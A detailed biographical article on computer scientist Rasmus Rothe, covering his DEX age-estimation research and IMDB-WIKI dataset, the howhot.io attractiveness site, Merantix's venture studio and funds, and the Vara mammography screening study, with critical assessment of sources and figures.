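# Rasmus Rothe: a professional biography, from computer vision at ETH Zurich to Merantix and the German AI Association

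## Education and research on estimating age from photographs (to 2015)

Rasmus Rothe (born 1989) is a German computer scientist and investor. As a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, he led a team that won an international competition in estimating people's ages from photographs. In 2016 he and Adrian Locher founded Merantix, a Berlin group that starts and funds AI companies. Since November 2025 he has chaired the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), the trade association of the country's AI companies. His career is of interest mainly because he now speaks for the AI industry on how governments should regulate it, after working in research and building companies. He and his co-authors published the method, data and error tables from the age-estimation research, so readers can check much of what later biographies say about it.

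### Studies, first jobs and HackZurich

According to Rise of AI's *Dr. Rasmus Rothe*, a speaker biography from a Berlin conference, Rothe did research at the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence while at school, and in 2007 his team won the world championship in RoboCup Junior, a youth robotics contest. He then studied computer science at Oxford, Princeton and ETH Zurich. The Org's *Rasmus Rothe*, a third-party career profile, lists an MEng from Oxford, a Master of Engineering from Princeton, a doctorate from ETH and a fellowship at Caltech. Wellfound's *Rasmus Rothe*, his own page on a startup jobs site, gives 2013 as the date for Oxford and is labelled "Profile not verified".

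The evidence for the Oxford and Princeton degrees comes from these profiles and biographies, not university records. The CSAuthors entry *Rasmus Rothe* lists Princeton's Department of Electrical Engineering as a former affiliation, and his co-authors on a 2013 paper about training classifiers included Sun-Yuan Kung, a Princeton professor of electrical engineering. These bibliographic records make a stay at Princeton very likely, but they don't show which degree he took there. The evidence for his early jobs is weaker. Wellfound lists him as a former "Employee" of Google and of Boston Consulting Group, with no dates or duties, so these could have been internships or longer posts.

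The organisers at Digital Festival say HackZurich, a weekend programming contest, was founded in 2014. That year's event ran from 10 to 12 October and drew more than 300 people in 101 teams, who had 40 hours to build an application, as EPFL's *An IEEE Student Branch team wins the 3rd prize at Hack Zurich* reported. Rothe's Wellfound page lists more than 500 participants and 125 teams for October 2015. He calls himself founder and director there, but his Berlin Science Week biography uses "co-founded". The organisers' 2019 team list has Jonathan Isenring as director and Rothe under "Content", so "co-founder" is the safer description. His biographies also call HackZurich the biggest hackathon in Europe, but the organisers called it "one of the largest".

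dblp's *Rasmus Rothe*, an entry in the standard computer science bibliography, lists his doctoral thesis as *A deep understanding from a single image*, ETH Zurich, 2016, without an exact date or a supervisor. Luc Van Gool of ETH's Computer Vision Lab co-wrote eight of the nine conference papers that Rothe published from 2014 to 2016, so he was very probably the supervisor. Those papers deal with problems such as merging overlapping detections of the same object, describing clothes, repairing compressed images and sharpening small ones. A jury biography, Falling Walls' *Rasmus Rothe*, credits him with "over 15 academic papers" from his student years. dblp has 16 entries, but two are preprints of papers also listed in their conference versions. Fourteen separate works, including the thesis, is therefore a better count, and at least one of those dates from his time at Merantix.

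### Networks, fine-tuning and probabilities

The age-estimation work used a convolutional neural network (CNN), a layered model that learns from examples to recognise patterns in images. Each layer applies filters, small grids of numbers that slide across the picture. At each position, the computer multiplies the grid by the pixels under it and adds up the products. The sum is high where the filter's pattern occurs, such as a dark-to-light edge. The next layer applies its own filters to these sums, so later layers can respond to larger and more abstract patterns. The network learns the numbers in its filters through training, which compares its answers with the correct labels and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, many thousands of times.

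A large network has far too many parameters to learn from a few thousand photographs, so researchers usually fine-tune an existing one. They take a network already trained on a big general collection and train it further on data for the narrower task. Filters for edges and textures carry over, and the further training only has to adapt them.

A network that sorts images into classes ends in one raw score per class. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of class i, its probability is

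o_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Every result is positive, and the results add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

### How DEX estimates an age

Entrants in the competition had to estimate apparent age, the age other people judge a face to be, which can differ from the person's real age. The organiser, ChaLearn, supplied 4,699 face photographs, each labelled with the average of at least ten people's guesses. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool's workshop paper of December 2015, *DEX* (short for Deep EXpectation), describes the method they entered.

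The method first located the face. Because photographs from the internet can be tilted, sideways or occasionally upside down, the team ran an existing face detector on rotated copies of each image, at every 5 degrees from −60 to 60 and also at −90, 90 and 180. That made 28 versions including the original. The program then rotated the photograph to the angle that gave the strongest detection. Each rotation took about one second, so each photograph took roughly half a minute. In fewer than 0.2% of images the detector found no face, and the program used the whole picture.

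Most rival teams aligned faces using landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2016) explain why they rotated the images instead in *Deep expectation of real and apparent age from a single image*, the longer journal version. Landmark detectors are more exact when they work, but they failed on about 5% of the competition's images, compared with about 1% for the rotation method, and such failures are hard to spot. A CNN also handles a slightly crooked face much better than a crop of the wrong part of the image.

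The program then crops the photograph around the detected face, leaving a margin of 40% of the face's width on each side and 40% of its height above and below, because hair, neck and surroundings improve the estimate. If the face already fills the frame, the program repeats the border pixels so that the face always sits in the same place. It then squeezes the result to 256 by 256 pixels.

The crop goes into VGG-16, a 16-layer network from Oxford already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object. The team replaced its 1,000 outputs with 101, one for each age from 0 to 100. The journal version reports that training is unstable with the more obvious design, a single output that gives the age as a number (direct regression). The usual error measure squares the error, so a 30-year error counts a hundred times as much as a 3-year one, and a few unusual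 photographs can destabilize the whole network.

Classes avoid that problem and bring another, since the most probable class ignores everything the network has worked out about the other hundred. DEX therefore takes the expected value, the average of all ages weighted by their probabilities:

E = Σ y_i · o_i

Here y_i is the age that belongs to class i and o_i is its softmax probability. If the network gives 25 years a probability of 0.4, 30 years 0.3 and 40 years 0.3, the most probable age is 25, but the expected value is 25 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.3 = 31. The expected value is the better estimate if large errors matter more than small ones, because most of the probability lies above 25. The probabilities also show how uncertain the estimate is, which a single number cannot. The expected value can mislead when the probability is split between two distant ages. If 20 and 60 years each have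 a probability of 0.5, it is 40, an age to which the network gave zero probability.

For the final entry, the team fine-tuned 20 copies of the network on different random splits of the competition's photographs, each with 90% for training and 10% for checking. They enlarged the dataset by adding ten slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled versions of every image. DEX's final estimate is the average of the 20 networks' estimates.

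### The IMDB-WIKI photographs

The competition supplied 2,476 photographs for training, which is very few for a network of this size. Rothe, Radu Timofte and Van Gool therefore built a much larger collection, IMDB-WIKI. They fine-tuned the network on it after pretraining on ImageNet and before fine-tuning on the competition's images. This extra step mattered more than anything else in the design.

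Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool used a program to copy the birth dates and pictures of the 100,000 most popular actors on the film site IMDb. They also copied the profile pictures from Wikipedia pages about people. They kept the images that came with a date and subtracted the birth date from it to get the person's real age. The workshop paper counts 461,871 images from IMDb and 62,359 from Wikipedia, 524,230 in total. *IMDB-WIKI*, the project page, lists 523,051, of which 460,723 show 20,284 celebrities from IMDb. The difference of 1,179 images is too small to affect any result. For training, they dropped pictures with a second strongly detected face and randomly removed some pictures of people at the most common ages so that the network would not be biased towards those ages. This left 260,282 pictures.

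Nobody checked the age labels by hand, and they can be wrong in several ways. The date in a caption may be false. It normally gives only the year, and the formula on the project page assumes that every photograph was taken in the middle of that year. Many IMDb images are film stills, and a film can take years to come out, so a still shot in 2003 but dated 2005 gives the actor an age two years too high. A picture on an actor's page that contains only one face usually, but not always, shows that actor. Rothe and colleagues wrote that they "can not vouch for the accuracy" of the ages.

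A test in the journal version suggests that volume can make up for inaccurate labels. On CACD, another celebrity collection, a network trained on 145,275 uncorrected images was off by 4.785 years on average, while one trained on 7,600 hand-cleaned images was off by 6.521. Because the first set was about 19 times as large, the test shows only that many rough labels worked better than a few good ones, which was the choice the team faced.

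### What the validation results show

The workshop paper compares three ways of estimating age with a single network, with and without IMDB-WIKI. The figures are the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are off, on the competition's 1,136 validation images.

| Training before the competition's photographs | Direct regression | Most probable age | Expected value |
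|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 5.007 | 7.216 | 6.082 |
| ImageNet, then IMDB-WIKI | 3.531 | 3.349 | 3.221 |

With IMDB-WIKI, the expected value's error is 0.31 years lower than direct regression's. Without it, direct regression is better by more than a year, probably because the classifier has too few examples of each age. The competition's 2,476 photographs average about 25 for each of the 101 classes, with far fewer for children and the old. A classifier also treats 41 and 42 as unrelated categories, so training on a photograph of someone aged 41 does little to improve its estimates for 42. Regression avoids this problem because its single numerical output places the two ages next to each other. With 260,282 photographs from IMDB-WIKI, the average rises to over 2,500 per class, and the classifier is no longer at a disadvantage.

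In the journal version, Rothe and colleagues repeated the comparison with fewer, broader age classes, and the results support this reading. Without IMDB-WIKI, direct regression had an error of 5.586 years. The expected value over 101 classes was again worse, at 5.965. Its error fell to 5.522 with 25 classes of roughly equal numbers of photographs and to 5.369 with 10, both slightly better than regression. The method therefore needs enough photographs per class, not necessarily a huge dataset, and 2,476 images are too few for 101 classes.

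Direct regression without IMDB-WIKI had an error of 5.007 years in one paper and 5.586 in the other, on the same validation images. That difference of 0.58 years is larger than the expected value's 0.31-year advantage in the main comparison, so small gaps between methods in this table may not be reliable. The expected value also beat regression in the repeat with IMDB-WIKI (3.252 years against 3.650), and its advantage there is probably real. But the extra photographs cut the error of the expected value by 2.86 years and that of regression by 1.48. Most of DEX's accuracy came from the data, with a modest amount from the formula.

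### The 2015 competition

The organisers did not score entries in years. Some faces are hard to date, and people's guesses about them scatter widely, so a miss on such a face should cost less. With x for the estimate, μ for the average human guess and σ for the standard deviation of the guesses (a measure of their scatter), the error for one photograph is

ε = 1 − e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

The error is 0 for a perfect estimate and approaches 1 for one that is far off. If people judge a face to be 30 on average, with a σ of 4, and the estimate is 33, the exponent is −9/32, or −0.281, and the error is 1 − 0.755 = 0.245. If people had agreed more closely, with a σ of 2, the same three-year miss would give an error of 0.675. A team's score is the average error over all test images.

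DEX came first with a score of 0.265, just ahead of a team called ICT-VIPL with 0.271. Five teams in the final table beat the human reference of 0.34. A program that missed every face by 0.78 standard deviations would score 0.265, and one that missed every face by 0.91 would score 0.34, so DEX's lead over the human reference was clear but modest. The organisers had published the human figure during the earlier development phase, so it may not refer to the same photographs as the final scores.

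The 115 teams in the paper's abstract are those that registered, and the final ranking includes only 11. The win still earned some recognition in the field, and the workshop paper received the event's best paper award.

In *DEX*, the fact sheet they sent the organisers on 15 September, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) name Rothe as team leader and say the work took about eight weeks at 40% of the main author's time, or some 16 working days. They also asked for a larger dataset next time "to reduce the advantage of training on external data", which was largely how they had won. ICT-VIPL had also trained on large outside collections of faces, and combined 10 networks of a different design.

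DEX could still fail badly. The workshop paper shows a face that people judged to be 57 and a single DEX network estimated at 27.5. An 11-year-old was estimated at 26 and a 15-year-old at 27. Rothe and colleagues attribute the failures to the detector missing the face or picking one in the background, or to poor images (dark, old, or with glasses in the way). Six of the seven failures they show received estimates between 26 and 36, regardless of the correct age. A weighted average would be expected to fall in this range when the network has little information, since the competition's photographs are mostly of people from 20 to 40. Overestimating a child's age is the worse error when the aim is to keep minors from buying alcohol, one of the applications listed in the journal version.

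The journal version adds an experiment to test which parts of the face most affect the network's age estimates. The team covered one strip of the face at a time and measured how much the error rose. Covering a horizontal strip across the eyes raised it most, followed by one between the nose and the upper lip. Random blocks covering less than a fifth of the image had little effect, but covering more than 40% made the estimates unreliable.

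### Later results and the question of consent

The same approach worked for real age. On MORPH, a standard collection of police photographs, the journal version reports an average error of 2.68 years, compared with 3.45 for the best earlier result and 6.30 for human judges in another study. On the much smaller FG-NET set, the average error was 3.09 years.

Such comparisons are less reliable than their decimal places imply. Several rival methods in the MORPH table split the images into training and test sets differently, and Rothe and colleagues note that those results "are not directly comparable". They also tested networks on collections other than the ones they were trained on, and found that a network trained on MORPH reproduced MORPH's age pattern on the competition's photographs, with larger errors. A good score on one collection therefore partly reflects how well a network has learned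 the patterns particular to that collection. A 2017 paper that Rothe wrote with some of the competition's organisers used another set of faces, APPA-REAL, to estimate both real and apparent age.

IMDB-WIKI stayed online with the trained networks, free to download. Its files hold names, birth dates and the position of each face. The team collected the data automatically, and the project page does not mention asking the people in the pictures for permission. Under the terms, the dataset is for academic research only, copyright stays with the original owners, and the team will remove an image if it "belongs to you". This offer applies to the owner of a photograph, who is often not the person in it, and removal does not affect copies that others have already downloaded or networks already trained on them. The age models were also used outside research. According to the project page, they ran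 on howhot.io, a public website that Rothe helped to build.

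## The dating-photo study and the howhot.io website (2015 to 2016)

The age estimates on howhot.io came from the DEX research, and the attractiveness ratings came from a study of dating-app photographs. In that study, *Some like it hot*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (2015) asked whether a computer can predict how a particular person will rate a face it has not seen before. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, published the paper in 2016.

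Most earlier research predicted the average rating of a face across a group of people. A face that half the raters love and half dislike can get the same average as one that everybody finds ordinary. *Can deep learning help you find the perfect match?* (2015) instead modelled one person's taste, using its author's labels for more than 9,000 profile pictures from the dating app Tinder. The model predicted those labels from image features produced by a network already trained on a different task. Few users would label that many pictures, so Rothe and colleagues filled the gaps in each person's ratings with information from everyone else's.

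### The Blinq data

The ratings came from Blinq, a Zurich dating app that showed users one person at a time to like or dislike. Two people who liked each other could chat. Before the experiments, Rothe and colleagues removed minors, everyone over 37, anyone who had received fewer than ten ratings, and bisexual and homosexual users, because they were "only a small minority". They used only the first photograph in each profile, since most users decide based on that one.

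This left 17.33 million ratings and 13,210 people (4,650 women and 8,560 men), with a median age of 25. The paper does not mention whether Blinq asked its users before passing on the data. The team planned to publish the anonymised ratings and the network's numerical descriptions of the photographs.

Men liked 44.81% of the women they rated, and women liked 8.58% of the men. A program that always answered "dislike" would correctly predict about 91% of women's ratings. Because of this imbalance, the paper predicts only men's ratings.

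The men had given 11.27 million ratings, covering 28% of all possible pairs of a man and a woman in the data. The average woman had received about 2,400 ratings, which is unusually many for this kind of research.

### How the method predicts a rating

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from the ratings of many people. If two men have agreed about hundreds of women, one man's opinion of another woman is good evidence about the other's. Matrix factorisation is a common way to do this. It starts from a large table with a row for each man and a column for each woman, in which a like is 1, a dislike is −1 and most cells are empty. The program gives each man m a short list of numbers, P_m, for his preferences, and each woman f a list of the same length, Q_f, for how men perceive her appearance. The predicted rating is the product of the two lists:

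R_mf ≈ P_m · Q_f

The program calculates the product by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. The lists in the paper have 20 numbers each. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. The program adjusts them step by step until the products match the known ratings as closely as possible, then uses the numbers to fill the empty cells.

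With lists of only two numbers, suppose that man A has P = (0.9, −0.4) and man B has P = (0.1, 0.9). For a woman with Q = (0.8, −0.5), the predictions are

A: 0.9 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.92

B: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.37

If anything above zero counts as a like, A will like her and B will not.

Ordinary matrix factorisation ignores the photographs. Rothe and colleagues added them through a network of the same type as in DEX, VGG-16, which turns each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers describing what is in it. They cropped the pictures generously, with three times the face's height below it, so the description covers the upper body and some of the background too. The similarity of two photographs, S_fg, is 1 if their lists point in exactly the same direction and lower the more they differ. The program then looks for the P and Q that make this total as small as possible:

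L = ½ Σ (R_mf − P_m · Q_f)² + (α₁/2)(‖P‖² + ‖Q‖²) + (α₂/2) Σ (S_fg − Q_f · Q_g)²

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the known ratings. The middle term penalises large numbers, which keeps the program from fitting noise in the data. The last sum, which is new, covers pairs of women, f and g, and grows when the product of their Q lists differs from the similarity of their photographs. The constants α₁ and α₂ set how much the extra terms count, and both were 0.1 for the dating data.

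Suppose another woman has Q = (0.2, 0.9). The product of her list and that of the woman above is 0.16 − 0.45 = −0.29. If the similarity of their photographs is 0.8, it differs from the product by 1.09, and the pair adds 1.09², or about 1.19, to the last sum. The program can reduce this by moving the two lists closer together, unless they must stay apart to fit the men's ratings.

A woman who has just joined has no ratings, so her Q has to come from her photograph alone. A single formula for converting photographs into Q worked poorly. Instead, the program rebuilds the description of her photograph as a weighted mixture of known women's photographs, with a penalty on using dissimilar ones. (It takes that penalty from the known woman whose photograph is most like hers.) It then mixes the known women's Q lists in the same proportions. If the new photograph comes out as 0.7 of the first woman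 in the example and 0.3 of the other, the estimate is

Q = 0.7 × (0.8, −0.5) + 0.3 × (0.2, 0.9) = (0.62, −0.08)

The prediction for A is then 0.59, a fairly clear like. For B it is −0.01, too close to zero to mean much.

### What the study found

The team trained the system on half of the men and women and tested it on ratings it had not used. Always giving the most common answer was right 54.92% of the time. The other results depend on what the program knows about the woman:

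| Known about the woman | Without the visual term | With the visual term |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 75.90% | 75.92% |
| 10 ratings | 72.92% | 78.68% |
| 100 ratings | 79.82% | 81.82% |
| Full history | 83.62% | 83.64% |

The photograph alone therefore provides almost three quarters of the improvement from the baseline to the full history. It also helps more than ten ratings without visual information. Ten ratings are too few to determine a list of 20 numbers, and the visual term helps by pulling the list towards the lists of women who look similar.

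Once there are many ratings, the list depends almost entirely on them, because the sum over ratings grows with each new one while the weight of the visual term stays the same. The photograph also adds little information by then, since the men were already reacting to it when they gave their ratings.

It is less clear how much of the 75.92% accuracy reflects personal taste. The baseline gives the same answer for every woman, and the results include no comparison with a program that uses only each woman's general popularity with men. If men mostly agree, such a program would also do much better than 55%. Rothe and colleagues found that the Q lists were strongly correlated with overall attractiveness, so much of the accuracy probably comes from shared taste. They also found groups of men who preferred different groups of women, so personal taste plays some part.

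They repeated the experiment on MovieLens, a collection of 10 million film ratings, using posters in place of profile pictures. With ten known ratings per film, the visual term cut the average error from 1.031 to 0.872 stars. With 100 ratings, it raised the error slightly, from 0.740 to 0.780. Posters are much less informative about films than profile pictures are about dating profiles, and weak evidence can make predictions worse once better evidence is available.

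### The launch of howhot.io

The howhot.io website launched on 5 January 2016, according to *#howhot* (2016), its listing on the new-products site Product Hunt. Visitors uploaded a photograph and received an estimated age and a rating on a scale from "Hmm..." to "Godlike". Rothe developed the technology as a doctoral student at ETH, as Trend Hunter's *Robotically Judged Dating Platforms* reports. Jan Berchtold, co-founder of the dating app Blinq, hoped to add it to the app to show users which of their photographs were likely to do best.

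Some coverage got Rothe's role wrong. Brit + Co's *Not Sure About the Dating Site That Uses AI to Rank Your Hotness?* calls him "Blinq founder" and describes the app as Swedish. Berchtold and Alex Zimmermann founded Blinq in 2013.

The website gave every visitor one general score and left out the paper's main idea, which was to predict which people would like them. Zimmermann explained in Global Dating Insights' *Swiss Dating Startup Blinq Builds Prize-Winning Algorithm That Calculates Your Attractiveness* that the team had simplified the method. They ranked the men and women on Blinq by their ratings and trained a network to predict whether a face belonged in, for example, the top 10% or 20% of its gender. The training used over 100,000 images and 20 million ratings, more than the filtered data in the paper.

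### Reception and criticism

By the next day #howhot was trending on Twitter, according to DW's *#Howhot app decides your attractiveness quotient* (2016). Much of the fun came from the site's mistakes, such as rating the advertising mascot Mr. Peanut "nice" and giving the television cook Nigella Lawson a low score. The paper's method uses the whole picture when it finds no clear face, so it produces a score for any image. If the website did the same, that would explain how Mr. Peanut got a rating.

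Photofeeler's *Is HowHot.io Fake?* calls the site "not at all reliable". Photofeeler sells ratings by human voters and was trying to win over disappointed users. Its evidence was a handful of results from social media, where people mostly share the odd ones. But the research gives the complaint some support. On a standard set of women's faces, the paper's predictions of average beauty correlated at 0.47 with the human ratings. This was better than earlier methods, but it explains only about 22% of the variation in ratings between faces. On Blinq's photographs, the paper's models were off by 3.61 years on average for age and got the gender wrong 11% of the time. The website's networks were trained differently, so its error rates may have been different.

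The score depended on the photograph as well as the person in it. Rothe and colleagues found that popular Instagram filters, which leave the shape of the face unchanged, raised the predicted ratings. This makes the score useful for choosing a profile picture but a poor basis for judging anyone's looks.

Attractiveness was also harder to predict than most features of a face in later experiments. *Server, server in the cloud. Who is the fairest in the crowd?* (2017), an essay that discusses howhot.io, tested two networks on celebrity photographs that people had labelled "attractive" or not. A simple network was correct about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. A larger network pretrained on general photographs reached 76.3%, compared with 93.5% for predicting whether someone wore glasses.

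Other critics objected to the idea itself. Labmate Online's *From 'Hmm...' to 'Godlike'* reports complaints that the site was vain and promoted insecurity, and replies that it was harmless fun. The makers said in a disclaimer that attractiveness "is highly subjective" and varies between cultures, and that the algorithm had learned from Blinq users, who were mainly in Switzerland. They also asked people not to take the results too seriously. The warning about culture was accurate, but the site still rated everyone, whatever their culture, by the taste of Blinq's users.

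### The sale, and the claim of 150 million users

Blinq used howhot.io mainly to advertise its app. Global Dating Insights reported in *Swiss Startup Blinq Puts Proximity Dating App & AI Attractiveness Tool Up For Sale* that the company was offering both the site and the app for sale in autumn 2016 as it moved into location-based advertising. The founders said 3% of the site's visitors went on to download the app. By then the app had about 700,000 downloads but only about 30,000 monthly users.

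Edmunds reports in *Swiss Dating App Blinq Bought By Ad Firm APG* that the outdoor advertising company APG|SGA bought Blinq and that both founders joined APG|SGA. The company listing *BLINQ AG* on startup.ch lists the takeover under 2 February 2017. Edmunds names no separate buyer for howhot.io, and according to the 2017 essay, Blinq no longer offered the rating service. Rothe had already moved on to Merantix in Berlin.

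Merantix writes in a later biography that Rothe "launched a face recognition service with 150m+ users", and Rise of AI credits him with an age-recognition algorithm with the same number of users. The figure also appears in his Berlin Science Week biography and in Jon Krohn's *How to found and fund your own AI startup*, a podcast page from January 2024. None of these sources names the service, but it is probably howhot.io. "Face recognition" would be the wrong term for that site, since it normally means identifying who someone is.

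The figures from 2016 are much lower:

| Period | Reported use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First two days | over 2 million visits | Brit + Co |
| First two weeks | over 5 million unique visitors, over 20 million images | Blinq, in Global Dating Insights |
| First month | over 50 million pictures | Rothe and colleagues |
| January to autumn 2016 | 15 million unique visitors | Blinq's founders, in Global Dating Insights |

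The founders gave the figure of 15 million while trying to sell the site, when they had a strong incentive to quote the highest number they could defend. By then, traffic had fallen to 500,000 visitors a month. At that rate, going from 15 million to 150 million would have taken more than 22 years.

The biographies may reach 150 million users by counting pictures as users, but that would require ten pictures per visitor, compared with about four in the first two weeks. They may also include people who used other products built on the age models, which anyone could download for research, but then the figure would not describe a service that Rothe launched. There appears to be no first-hand source for 150 million users of any kind. The best-supported figure for howhot.io is about 15 million unique visitors by autumn 2016, which comes from its owners.

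## Merantix and the AI Campus Berlin (2016 to 2026)

Rothe and Adrian Locher founded Merantix in Berlin in 2016, the year of Rothe's doctoral thesis. Locher had studied economics and business administration at the University of St. Gallen and built up DeinDeal, a Swiss online marketplace that the Ringier Group later bought, according to EU-Startups' *German VC Merantix Capital closes €103 million fund for early-stage AI startups* (2026). Schulte (2021), in *Merantix and Softbank work together*, calls Locher chief executive. Rothe was chief technical officer when Tech.co interviewed him in 2023 for *Inside Merantix, Europe's All-Encompassing AI Ecosystem*.

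The company's first projects were in healthcare, finance and the car industry. In *Challenges when building an AI product*, a lecture at TU Munich, Rothe (2019) explained how this work differed from research. Academics usually keep the training data fixed, change the model and measure its performance. In industry, the required performance is fixed, and a team can change both the data and the model to reach it.

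Some of the advice in his slides also qualifies his doctoral work. DEX learned from 260,000 photographs with unchecked age labels, but by 2019 he was warning that label errors have a "huge impact on performance" and advising companies to get high-quality annotations. He also cautioned against treating softmax outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Mistakes mattered more by then, and one slide on medical imaging shows overlooking a sick patient as far worse than a false alarm.

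### How the venture studio works

A venture studio starts companies with its own staff and capital and keeps a share in them. Founders can join Merantix before they have settled on an idea. They work with the studio's team, test ideas with companies in its network and develop a product at the Berlin campus. If the idea proves viable, the project becomes a separate company with its own management.

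Merantix used to invest €1 million in each of its startups for 15% of the equity, according to Invest in Berlin's *New Fund for AI Startups* (2023). If the 15% is the share after the investment, those terms imply a valuation of about €6.7 million per startup (€1 million / 0.15).

An ordinary venture fund chooses among existing companies and negotiates the price with their founders, often while competing with other investors. A studio can set standard terms and gets to know the founders before it commits much money. But it also spends staff time on ideas that fail, and its results depend on a small number of companies.

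Merantix had built three companies by January 2020 and seven by September 2021, when it planned to build up to ten more over the next few years. Invest in Berlin put the total at ten in November 2023.

### The funds

Merantix announced a €25 million fund in January 2020. The anchor investors included Trusted Insight, the American foundations Robert Wood Johnson and W.K. Kellogg, and European family offices. Rothe told Silicon Canals that research had progressed a lot, but "transferring know-how into real-world applications turned out to be more challenging".

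In September 2021 the technology investor SoftBank agreed to put money into Merantix's venture fund through its Vision Fund 2. Schulte reports that the amount was undisclosed. *Merantix and SoftBank Investment Advisers agree on strategic partnership*, a notice from Merantix's law firm YPOG, says the two companies also planned to promote AI technology together in Germany.

Later reports give a higher figure for the first fund. Tech.co put it at $35 million in 2023, and The Next Web's *Merantix Capital closes a €103m fund to back early-stage European AI* put it at "roughly €30m". The two figures are compatible, since $35 million was about €32 million at 2023 exchange rates. No published breakdown confirms it, but the original €25 million figure is probably lower because it leaves out SoftBank's contribution, which would then have been about €5 million to €7 million.

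By November 2023 Merantix was raising a €100 million fund, and on 4 June 2026 it announced the final close at €103 million. Tech.eu's *Merantix Capital launches €103M fund for early-stage European AI startups* (2026) reports that half is for companies started with the studio and half for direct investments in young startups elsewhere in Europe. The first fund had backed only studio companies. Invest in Berlin pointed out that direct investing is harder for Merantix because it has less control over the price.

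The firm plans about 40 investments of roughly €1 million to €3 million each. The fund can afford an average of just under €2.6 million per investment, before fees and any follow-up investments. EU-Startups lists several comparable European funds, including one of €128 million and another with a target of €110 million, so the fund's size is respectable but not exceptional.

Both American foundations invested again, which suggests that they were reasonably satisfied with the first fund. The new investors include the asset manager Union Investment, the forklift maker Jungheinrich and KPMG Germany. Merantix offers its investors access to young AI companies and the chance to run pilots with them. These pilots could help startups find early customers, but a pilot with one of the fund's own investors is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an outsider.

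### Vara and breast screening

Vara, legally MX Healthcare, is the studio company with the most published evidence. Its software reads mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Under the original plan, shown in Rothe's 2019 slides, the AI would automatically read the normal screening examinations, about 97% of the total, and specialist radiologists would examine the suspicious 3%. The software received its first European certificate as a medical device in September 2019, according to *PRAIM*, the University of Lübeck's project page for a study it ran with the company.

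*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, Nature Medicine) reports the results of that study. The study covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, screened by 119 radiologists at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and may recall the woman for more tests.

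Vara's software uses CNNs trained on more than two million images, and gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). One model tags about 60% of examinations as "normal" before anyone reads them. Another is a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist calls one of these normal, the software shows an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look. The alert appears only after the radiologist's judgement so that it doesn't influence the first reading. The remaining examinations get no tag or alert.

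Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079.

### Adjusting for the radiologists' choices

That freedom caused a serious problem. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to work quickly through the examinations tagged "normal" and went back to their usual software for the rest, so the control group had more of the suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

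They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its tag and the radiologists reading it, and weighted the data accordingly. Suppose that, for one pair of radiologists, 80 of 100 "normal" examinations and 40 of 100 others are in the AI group. Each examination gets a weight equal to the fraction of its kind that is in the other group. For the "normal" ones, this gives 80 × 0.2 = 16 in the AI group and 20 × 0.8 = 16 in the control group. For the others, it gives 40 × 0.6 = 24 and 60 × 0.4 = 24, so both groups have the same mix.

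The adjustment matters a great deal to the results:

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted detection rate is 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), compared with only about 8% higher before adjustment. The adjustment also changes the AI group's recall rate from clearly worse to slightly better, though the small advantage could be due to chance. The model corrects only for the tag and the radiologists, and correcting for the tag should make the AI group's recall rate look worse. The reversal must therefore come from differences between radiologists, some of whom recall many more women than others.

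The method is reasonable, and the result stayed much the same under several alternative analyses. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which a sound method should find no effect. The test gave a difference of 0.8%, but the interval, from −9.9% to +11.6%, is too wide to rule out a remaining bias of several percent. The study supports the view that the software helps radiologists find more cancers, but how many more is much less certain.

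### Which cancers the software helped to find

The safety net led radiologists to change their assessment in 1,077 cases, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. This is direct evidence of a benefit, since the radiologists had first judged the images normal.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some would never have become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. The adjusted rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance.

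A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds. If the extra detections matter, fewer interval cancers should appear later. Eisemann and colleagues did not have this data yet and expected to need two to three years of follow-up.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without software from a competitor of Vara. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes total interval cancers as comparable between the groups. The trial strengthens the general case for AI in screening, but its software and procedure differed from Vara's.

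According to Eisemann and colleagues' statement of competing interests, Vara paid for the study and helped to design it, collect and interpret the data, and write the report. Three of the 14 authors were Vara employees with stock options, five were radiologists who took part as Vara's customers, and the lead investigator, Alexander Katalinic, had received consulting and speaker fees from the company. Two Lübeck researchers without declared ties did the statistical analysis, and Vara employees reviewed it. The anonymised data and the analysis code are public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

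*PRAIM*, Vara's summary, leaves out most of these limits. It says radiologists spent 43% less time on examinations tagged "normal", but this compares them with the other examinations in the AI group. Clear cases are quicker to read anyway, and the study could not measure reading times without AI.

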